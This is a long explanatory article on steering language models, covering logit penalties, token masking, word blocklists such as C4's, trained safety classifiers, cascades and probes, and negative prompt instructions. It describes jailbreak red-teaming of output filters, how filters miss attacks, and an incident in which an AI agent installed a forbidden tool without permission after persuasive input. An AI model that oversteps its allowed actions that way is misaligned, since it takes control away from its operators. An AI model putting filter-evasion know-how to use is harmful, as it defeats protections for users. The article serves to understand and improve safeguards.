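# Steering language models by soft pressure or hard objective: blocklists, reweighting and how they fail

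## What a soft pressure is and what a guarantee would be

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, the opening of a story or half a line of code, it computes which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants, writing aids and coding tools all work this way. The companies that build them usually want to keep some things out of the text, such as insults, instructions for making a poison or a phrase readers are tired of, and want other things in it, such as a polite tone or a valid file format.

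A *soft pressure* is an intervention that changes how likely a behaviour is without ruling it out or bounding how often it occurs. Asking a model to avoid the word "cheap" is an example. A *hard objective* is a requirement stated as a test or a limit, together with a mechanism that enforces or certifies it. A *test* is a rule or program that takes a text and decides whether it is allowed. A program that holds back every text containing "cheap" makes avoiding the word a hard objective.

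The literature also uses "hard" and "soft" in other ways. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls control over content hard and control over attributes such as sentiment soft. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) classes a requirement as hard if a script can check it ("exactly 100 words") and as soft if a person has to judge it (an emotional tone). Both schemes classify requirements, while the definitions above classify interventions, so a developer who only asks for exactly 100 words is applying a soft pressure, even though a script can check the count. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the definitions above. Its hard constraints must hold exactly (the program compiles), and its soft ones give graded feedback (the share of tests the program passes so far).

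### How a model writes

Models read and write in *tokens*, units that are often a word or part of a word. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, according to *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post by Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon. " Paris" with a space in front is one token and "Paris" without the space is another. The rarer lower-case " paris" has no token of its own, so the model assembles it from " par" and "is".

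At each step the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. It then multiplies that list by a large matrix, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) sets out, and obtains one score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the *logit*. A function named *softmax* turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The formula raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total so that the results add up to 1. The temperature, T, sharpens the distribution when it is low and flattens it when it is high. When T = 1, it has no effect.

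The program must then pick a token, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this stage, describes the usual rules. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and draws one at random. Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

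### Discouraging a word and excluding it

Softmax gives every token with a finite logit some probability, because e raised to any finite power is greater than zero. That probability is often tiny. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes distributions in which thousands of tokens each have a probability between one in a million and one in ten thousand. But the chance that a rare token appears grows with the length of the answer. A token with a probability of one in 100,000 at every step has about a 1% chance of appearing in an answer of 1,000 tokens.

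Suppose a developer wants less of some word and lowers its logit by an amount b. The new probability is

p′ = p·e⁻ᵇ / (p·e⁻ᵇ + 1 − p)

A word with a probability of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. Lowering its logit by 5 divides the odds by e⁵, about 148, which leaves odds of 0.061 to 1, or a probability of about 6%. The word will still appear about once in every seventeen such situations. The same penalty has little effect on a word that the context makes almost certain. It lowers a probability of 10% to 0.07%, but lowers 99.9% only to 87%.

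Latitude's post reports that GPT-3, asked for the capital of France, gave " Paris" a probability of 41%. When Latitude lowered that token's logit by 1, the probability fell to 20%, close to the 21% that the formula predicts. " Paris" was still the most likely token, just ahead of " par" at 18%, so greedy search gave the same answer.

A larger penalty shrinks a token's remaining probability without removing it. OpenAI's programming interface accepts a bias on each token from −100 to 100, and the help page describes −100 as a value that "will in most cases block" the token. Mathematically, a penalty of 100 multiplies the odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Nobody will ever see such an unlikely event, and a computer may round the number down to zero, but the token is blocked only because the penalty is so large. *Token masking* sets the probability to exactly zero, usually by replacing the logit with minus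 infinity. *"Don't Say It!"* (2026), a study of models playing the word game Taboo, uses this method.

Ordinary sampling rules complicate this picture because top-k and top-p also set some probabilities to zero. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls the excluded tokens unreachable. But these rules exclude tokens by rank, not meaning, so an insult that fits its context well remains available, and a word excluded in one sentence can be allowed in the next.

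Further training does not produce an exact zero either. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who wants a model never to produce the token "bad". The developer samples many texts from the model, deletes those that contain "bad" and trains the model on the rest. The new model will tend to produce the token less often, but standard training methods never drive a softmax output to exactly zero, so any text that was possible before remains possible. The paper also includes a more general impossibility proof. Removing "bad" from the possible next tokens at every step and rescaling the other probabilities does enforce the ban.

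### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can steer a language model at five points. The developer can put instructions or examples in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write. While the model writes, the developer can change the logits or restrict the choice of tokens. Once the text is complete, an output filter (a word list or a classifier) can check it before the user receives it, and the program can discard it if it fails. The developer can also alter the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. Finally, the developer can change the weights, the stored numbers that determine all those computations, through further training or direct editing.

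Changes to the prompt, activations or weights take effect before the logits are computed, and they normally replace one set of finite logits with another. Softmax gives every token with a finite logit a nonzero probability, so these changes cannot exclude a word without some further mechanism. A word has to be excluded when tokens are chosen or when the finished text is checked.

### Four strengths of promise

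*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on safety guarantees, distinguishes a proof that a system meets its specification for all inputs from a sound upper bound on the probability that it fails. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction. For steering language models, it helps to add two more cases, a limit on an average and the common case in which there is no guarantee.

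The strongest guarantee is that every output passes the test. Kim and colleagues write it as p(y) > 0 ⇒ b(y) = 1, which means that if the system can produce the text y, the test b accepts it. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) gives a method with this guarantee for patterns that a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads text symbol by symbol, can recognise. The method estimates how likely each partial text is to end in a complete one that fits the pattern. The guarantee holds even if these estimates are poor, because at the last step the method gives probability zero to every token that would break the pattern. The proof assumes only that some permitted token is always available.

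Such a guarantee covers only compliance. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that always returns the same permitted sentence would satisfy it perfectly. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining what models write, therefore separates two properties. A method is *sound* if every text it produces satisfies the constraint, and *complete* if every text that satisfies the constraint has a nonzero probability of being produced. The one-sentence model is sound but far from complete, because it can produce only one of the permitted texts.

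A guarantee with a stated probability comes next in strength. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases like a user trying to turn a health service's chatbot into an adviser on tax fraud. Its certificate guarantees that, for every possible prompt x and every forbidden response y, the probability that the system answers x with y is at most ε. Because this covers every prompt, including the strings of odd characters that attackers use to get around a model's training, it establishes much more than a test on sample prompts can.

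A developer may instead keep the average cost of responses under a limit, but the average can stay under the limit even if a few responses are terrible. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) seek a stronger guarantee in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. They prove that, under their assumptions, generation stays within its safety budget with a probability approaching one. In their experiments, the measured rate of safe responses was 100% on Beaver-7B-v3 and 91.04% on Alpaca-7B. The proof applies to an exact solution of an optimisation problem with a given cost function. The program they tested approximates that solution, so the theorem may not describe the results its users get.

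A developer who relies on a prompt, a moderate logit penalty or further training usually has no guarantee, only a measured failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Soft pressure may still serve users better than a method with a guarantee. For example, a method that produces unwanted output once in a million responses may be preferable to one with a certified limit of one in a hundred, although the measured rate may not hold when the prompts change.

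### How small leaks add up

A *leak* is an unwanted behaviour that appears despite a method meant to prevent it. If a model leaks in 1 of every 1,000 responses, 10,000 responses will contain about ten leaks. If the responses are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995%. Ten appearances of an overused phrase do little harm, but a 99.9% success rate is a bad result when each leak is a usable set of instructions for making a poison.

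Small tests easily miss leaks this rare. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 100 responses has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and a test of 1,000 still has a 37% chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions every day. At a billion responses a day, a leak rate of one in a million means a thousand leaks a day.

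Real prompts also differ in how likely they are to produce a behaviour. Jones and colleagues give each prompt its own probability pᵢ and compute the chance of at least one failure across n prompts as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). They found that the few prompts with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk. An overall rate of 1 in 1,000 can mean that every prompt fails 0.1% of the time, or that one prompt in a thousand fails every time. Both cases produce about ten failures in 10,000 varied requests, but in the second, a user who finds a failing prompt can reuse it or publish it.

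Emde and colleagues calculate in the other direction, from the tolerable number of failures to the required rate. They imagine a system that handles 10 requests a second, about 315 million a year, and an owner who accepts one off-topic response a year. They estimate that this requires a ceiling of about one in a billion on the probability of a forbidden response. But the ceiling applies to each forbidden response separately, so the total can be much larger. With a million forbidden responses, each at one in a billion, the overall probability could be as high as one in a thousand.

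### Passing the test and behaving as intended

A guarantee covers only the test that someone wrote down. If a developer bans the string "Paris" and enforces the ban perfectly, the model can still write "the French capital" without breaking the guarantee. In Latitude's example, lowering the logit of " Paris" by 10 did not even block the name, because GPT-3 answered " paris", built from other tokens. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a cook who owns no pot. The developer blocks the token for "pot", and the recipe might then call for a saucepan. The page counts this as a success, though it may not help the cook.

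*"Don't Say It!"* reports the same effect from a stricter ban. The experimenters masked the forbidden words along with their inflected and derived forms, so the model had to use synonyms or roundabout descriptions. This is the goal in Taboo, where a player must describe a thing without using the listed words, but any such description is a failure for a company that wants to keep the subject out of its product.

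One response is to write a test that looks at meaning, but a test of unrestricted meaning cannot be as exact as a word list. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) starts with a list of banned phrasings, which a finite automaton can check for without error in as many steps as the text has symbols. It then considers policies on whether a text is true, what it does when run as a program, and what it leads a reader to do. Without restrictions, all of these are undecidable, meaning that no program can return the right verdict for every text. Narrower versions can be decidable, and a test that sometimes errs can still be useful.

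Vague requirements add another difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful would replace this problem with that of reliably reading beliefs out of a network. Developers instead use a *proxy*, something measurable that normally goes along with harm, but a proxy can fail once a system optimises against it (Goodhart's law).

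Sometimes the gap is narrow or absent. When a developer needs output that another program can parse, the requirement is about form, and a test of form captures all of it. Keeping the chatbot on topic is harder. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every forbidden response, so they compute their certificate on a finite dataset of off-topic responses instead. The ceiling computed from that dataset may not hold for an off-topic answer that nobody thought to collect.

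## Deciding what counts as a violation: word lists and classifiers

A developer who wants to guarantee that something stays out of a model's text first needs a test for it. The simplest kind is a *blocklist*, a list of words, phrases or patterns that may not appear. The alternative is a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to score new text. Both miss some violations and are prone to *overblocking*, or suppressing text that should have been allowed.

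### Strings, stems and patterns

Suppose a shop does not want its writing assistant to call the goods "cheap". The simplest test searches each text for those five letters. It takes one line of code and always gives the same result on the same text. It catches "cheaper" and "cheaply" as well, but it also blocks "cheapskate". Short strings are worse, because a search for "sex" blocks every mention of Essex and Sussex. Matching only whole words avoids these errors but lets "cheaper" through.

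A *stemmer* cuts words down to a root before the program compares them, so one entry covers "cheap", "cheaper" and "cheaply". Stemmers follow rules about word endings, which sometimes give the wrong result. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces "universe" and "university" to the same root, so a ban on one also blocks the other. It leaves irregular forms such as "bought" unchanged, so a ban on "buy" doesn't block "bought".

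A developer can specify exactly which forms of a word to ban with a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The pattern `\bcheap(er|est|ly)?\b` matches only "cheap", "cheaper", "cheapest" and "cheaply". In this pattern, `\b` marks the edge of a word, the bars separate alternatives and the question mark makes the ending optional. Regular expressions work best on text with a fixed format, such as card numbers and e-mail addresses, but they can also describe a stock phrase with a gap in the middle.

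None of these tests accounts for meaning. "Low-priced" passes all of them, while a customer's question about cheap flights fails, even though it isn't about the shop's goods. The developer can add "low-priced", then "budget", then "bargain", but each new entry causes new mistakes. For example, a ban on "budget" also blocks advice on household budgets.

### Precision and recall

To measure these mistakes, a developer takes a sample of texts, has a trusted judge label each one, and compares the labels with the test's verdicts. A true positive (TP) is a violation that the test flags, and a false positive (FP) is an acceptable text that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a violation it misses, and a true negative (TN) is an acceptable text it passes. Two ratios summarise the result:

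precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the test flags. The false-alarm rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of acceptable texts that the test flags.

Researchers often use word lists to count behaviours as well as to block them. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) checked one such list while studying how hard one has to push on a model's internal activations to make it refuse more requests. The program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm unable" or "As an AI". For the check, an independent judge labelled 160 answers from eight steering strengths, with equal numbers of refusals and other answers at each strength.

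The list flagged 47 answers as refusals, and 46 of them were, a precision of 97.9%. But the sample contained 80 refusals, so recall was only 57.5%. The list missed refusals that didn't use a stock phrase such as "I cannot". One type contained only the objection that a request "perpetuates a harmful stereotype".

Overall, the list and the judge agreed on 78.1% of the answers. Agreement dropped to 60% at a steering strength of 10 and to 50% at 20, the highest strength, where steering had damaged the model so badly that its output was repetitive and incoherent. Such text contains no refusal phrases, so the program scored it as "not a refusal" regardless of the judge's verdict. Since half the answers at each strength were refusals, a list that never found a phrase would agree with the judge 50% of the time.

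Khan and colleagues used a separate filter to remove the most degenerate outputs in their main experiment. They acknowledge that their word list undercounts refusals, so their estimates of the required steering strength are probably too high. A similar list would be a more serious problem in a study of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because it would count many polite refusals as compliance.

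### The word list behind C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages used to train early large models such as T5 and the Switch Transformer. Its makers started from an April 2019 copy of the web and deleted every page that contained an entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions.

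*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21%. The deleted pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the pages that stayed averaged about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and one match was enough to delete it.

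The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list was meant to remove obscene and hateful text, but it clearly also removed a good deal of ordinary writing. Not all of the remaining 69% were mistakes, since a page about politics can still be offensive.

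Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

They also estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets. The list had removed 42% of the pages the model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. These labels are rough. Some words on the list, including a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, may themselves lead the model to assign a dialect, which would inflate the gap. Even then, the deletions would be no more accurate, since the same word can be an insult from one speaker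 and friendly from another.

The list also missed some offensive text, because a writer can be hateful or lewd by innuendo without using a listed word. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web text for training, and they warned that models trained on what remains would do worse on text by and about minorities. They did not train models to measure that effect.

*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR 22.01, a later corpus built from web pages of late 2021. Its makers identified adult pages by web address instead of by wording, with a list of about 3.7 million addresses that schools use to control internet access. The list's maintainer updates it two or three times a week. This method doesn't flag a health page for using the word "sex". But the list also includes social networks where only some of the posts are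 adult, and it misses adult sites that nobody has added yet.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that requests for the name produced an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* found the same behaviour for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Willison (2024) listed six such names and noted that OpenAI's API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected. The cause therefore lay in the ChatGPT apps, and a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output.

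According to Willison, many of the six had complained that ChatGPT made defamatory statements about them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, whose name was probably the first on the list. OpenAI presumably wanted to prevent false claims about these people, but the filter checked for their names as a proxy. It therefore blocked every sentence that used one of the names, whether true or false, including sentences about other people called David Mayer.

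An attacker can also use an absolute block against the people using the service. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* reports that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image containing the name "David Mayer" could stop a ChatGPT session, and that the block on that name has since ended.

### Trained classifiers and thresholds

A classifier can learn distinctions that no list of words captures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts from a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not help anyone synthesise the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. A language model writes many example texts on both sides of each rule, and Anthropic trains the classifier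 on them. The two sides share most of their vocabulary, so the classifier has to learn from more than single words.

The classifier gives each text a score, and the developer chooses a *threshold* above which the text counts as a violation. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms, so neither figure means much alone. For tests at Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They could then compare how much harm the classifiers missed at the same refusal rate on ordinary chats.

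False-alarm rates vary by topic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's method, reports a rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. At the same level of protection, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry.

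Public classifiers vary even more. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran four of them and two of their own on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. They scored detection with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). The refusal-phrase list above has an F1 of 72.4. They also counted how often each classifier flagged prompts from PHTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

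| Classifier | F1, English prompts | F1, prompts in five other languages | PHTest prompts flagged | Hardest OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 89.9 | 88.3 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 88.1 | 85.5 | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 86.3 | 83.4 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 75.8 | 56.3 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard (Exstill) | 88.9 | 87.7 | 9.8% | 7.2% |

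Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and Polyglot-DC2-Guard have almost the same F1, but one flags more than eleven times as many of the hardest harmless prompts, a difference that a developer comparing only F1 would miss. The figures call for some caution, because Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, which makes the last model in the table and the chip design they are promoting. Where a classifier can answer "controversial", they also count that answer as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gives the higher F1. The OR-Bench set contains the thousand prompts that are hardest to recognise as harmless, so the results don't imply that a classifier would block 90% of ordinary traffic.

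### Why most blocked text can be harmless

Violations are usually rare in real traffic, which greatly lowers a filter's precision, the share of blocked outputs that are actually harmful. If 100 of a million outputs are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them blocks 95. If it also blocks 0.5% of the harmless outputs, that adds about 5,000, so about 98% of the outputs it blocks are harmless.

For a harmful share h, a recall r and a false-alarm rate f, the precision is

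precision = r·h / (r·h + f·(1 − h))

Better recall barely changes the result, since even a filter that caught all 100 harmful outputs would have a precision of only 2%. To make half of the filter's blocks correct at 95% recall, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to just under 0.01%.

This is also why precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in use. The refusal-phrase list had 97.9% precision on a sample in which half the answers were refusals. It wrongly flagged one of the 80 non-refusals, a false-alarm rate of 1.25%. If only 1 answer in 100 were a refusal, the formula would give a precision of about 32%, although this estimate is very uncertain because the false-alarm rate is based on a single mistake.

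One remedy is to check the flagged texts again. Suppose a second filter, with the same error rates but independent errors, is run on the 5,095 outputs that the first one flagged. It flags about 90 of the 95 harmful outputs and only 25 of the 5,000 harmless ones, so precision rises from 2% to 78%. Recall falls from 95% to 90%, because both filters now have to flag a harmful output. In practice the gain is smaller, since two filters trained on similar data tend to make mistakes on the same texts.

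### Cascades

Developers use two-stage classifiers, called *cascades*, mainly to save money. A cheap classifier checks everything and sends only what it flags to an expensive one. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time but never reaches the user. The developer can therefore set the first threshold very low, which is important because the second stage never receives what the first one misses.

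Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which the first classifier took about a third as much compute to run as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the second classifier on all the traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier uses more than three-quarters of that, so they looked for one that needed less compute.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that takes the activations a language model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. For one mid-sized open model, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. A probe requires access to the model's internals, so a company that builds on someone else's model through a programming interface usually cannot use one.

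Google DeepMind has deployed probes on its Gemini models to catch misuse for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a probe backed by a language model missed less harm than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The language model processed less than 10% of the traffic. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, OpenAI screens for biological misuse in a similar way, with a fast classifier that picks out text on the topic and a reasoning model that then decides whether the user may see the answer.

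### Checking an answer while it streams

Chat programs display text as the model writes it, so a filter that waits for the full answer makes the user wait too. Some programs check the text in blocks. Manohararajah and Thangarasa note that NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses blocks of 200 tokens by default. Larger blocks require fewer checks but make the user wait longer before anything appears. Showing the text first and checking it afterwards avoids the wait, but the user may read harmful text before the check finishes. Each check also takes time: Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured about 27 milliseconds for a short verdict from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, running on a current NVIDIA data-centre chip and serving a single user.

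Repeated checks also give a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If a filter checks a harmless answer 20 times as the model writes it, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of stopping the answer is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The real figure would be lower because successive checks share most of their text, but a threshold that works for single passages can still be too strict for long answers.

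Anthropic's newer system updates its score at every token. Cunningham and colleagues describe two adjustments that keep it from stopping at the first suspicious word. During training, they average the probe's raw scores over a window of 16 tokens. In use, they replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

The other adjustment deals with a problem in the training labels, which apply to whole conversations. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, since half the examples that begin this way carry the label "harmful". To avoid this, the researchers weight the error at each position t by

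wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at that position and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. This is the softmax function again, applied to positions in a text instead of tokens in a vocabulary. A low score on the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns harmful gets almost no weight, so training does not punish it. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a heavy penalty, which is appropriate, since in use a single alarm would cut off everything after it.

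The newer system also classifies each answer together with the user's question, while the older one classified prompts and answers separately. The answer "Mix them in equal parts" is fine if the question was about salad dressing, but may be a violation if it was about something else.

### What developers report about their own filters

Anthropic published the fullest set of figures in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its announcement of the method. The company tested the first version of its classifiers on 10,000 synthetic *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human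 testers, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later designs. They paid outside testers to look for a single strategy that could extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

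| Design | Computing cost relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers (older system) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

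The extra computing fell sharply, and Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model for the last design. The improvement in protection is less certain than it looks in the table, because the counts are so small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and payments also changed between rounds.

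The table also doesn't give a miss rate, because it counts successful strategies per attempt, and a single good strategy could produce any number of harmful answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured an ordinary miss rate on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attack sessions. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe on its own missed about 1.4% of the attacks. They note that this rate may be too low, because they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some of the harmful text had appeared.

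Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the paper, 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system would have refused during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The two rates are almost the same because nearly all traffic is harmless. But compared with the older system in the table, at 0.073%, the drop is only about a third, and two of the other designs refused less. Nobody has published how many of those refusals were correct. If 1 query in 10,000 was harmful, at most a fifth of the refusals could have been correct.

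### What happens after a hit

A program that flags a text can withhold it and show an error or a refusal. It can also discard the text and have the model write another, which works well for banned phrases because the user may never notice. Or it can send the request to a different model.

Anthropic relies heavily on transferring flagged requests to another model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when a classifier flags certain requests about cyberattacks, an older and less capable model answers instead. The user sees a notice, and the reply is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, and the conversation then pauses so they can edit the message. If a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system blocks the request instead of switching models. The classifiers also read files, search results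 and other material that the model takes in, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a switch.

Developers using the API get more information than ChatGPT's users did in 2024. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes a field that names the classifier behind a block, so developers can tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, which needs a different fix.

False alarms do less harm when the blocked question is transferred to another model, so a developer can tolerate many more of them. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the classifier blocked some questions that were very probably harmless, as a safety margin. The company judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would have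 delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology transfers in its tests. It says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no recall figure for either version. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the reduction came from greater accuracy and how much from a narrower definition of what to block.

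The weaker model's answers can be noticeably worse. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in independent tests, Fable 5's score on the hardest set of GPQA science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted the filter's refusals as failures. In a test of practical tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on those the safeguards diverted to the older model. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the filter may not account for the whole gap.

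## Telling the model what not to say

The easiest way to keep a word out of a model's text is to tell the model not to use it. A shop can put "Do not use the word 'cheap'" in its writing assistant's prompt without access to the logits or weights. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts collected from software code, found at least one negative instruction in roughly 31% of them. Most of these instructions restrict how the model does a task, and only 0.5% state the task itself.

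An instruction not to use a word is a soft pressure. The model processes it as part of the text it is continuing, and it changes the next token's logits by an amount nobody fixed in advance. No mechanism checks the result. Unlike a logit penalty, the instruction also contains the word it is meant to exclude. A word that has just appeared often becomes more likely to appear again, so "do not" has to outweigh that effect.

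Other text in the prompt, even a vaguer instruction, can also outweigh a clear prohibition. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a single incident involving an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer. The agent had been told specifically not to install a certain tool and, more generally, to be resourceful. After receiving forwarded material that made the general instruction more prominent, it installed the tool without waiting for permission.

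### Semantic pressure

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied when these instructions fail, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The test used 2,500 prompts, each with one natural one-word answer, including idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts ("The capital of France is ___"), everyday knowledge and surreal sentences. A second language model answered each prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word.

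Each prompt had two versions. The baseline asked for exactly one English word, and the other added an instruction not to use the expected word anywhere in the answer. Rana drew 16 answers per prompt from the second version, 40,000 in all, and counted a violation whenever the forbidden word appeared.

*Semantic pressure* is the probability that the model would produce the word if nobody had told it to avoid it. Rana calculates it from the baseline prompt as

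P₀ = Σᵥ P(v | prompt) · P(end | prompt, v)

Here v runs over the ways of writing the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a leading space. The second factor is the probability that the word ends after v, so "Parisian" doesn't count. If the model would answer " Paris" 80% of the time and "Paris" 10% of the time, and always end the word there, the semantic pressure is 0.9.

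Rana then fitted a curve to the violations:

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

At P₀ = 0.9 the sum in brackets is −0.466, which gives a violation rate of about 39%. The instruction therefore cuts the word's frequency by more than half but leaves it in roughly two answers out of five. The curve starts at 5% for a word the model would never have used and reaches 45% for one it would always have used. The observed rates rise in much the same way:

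| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 4.4–6.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 9.8–18.3% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 16.5–26.6% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 18.3–25.9% |
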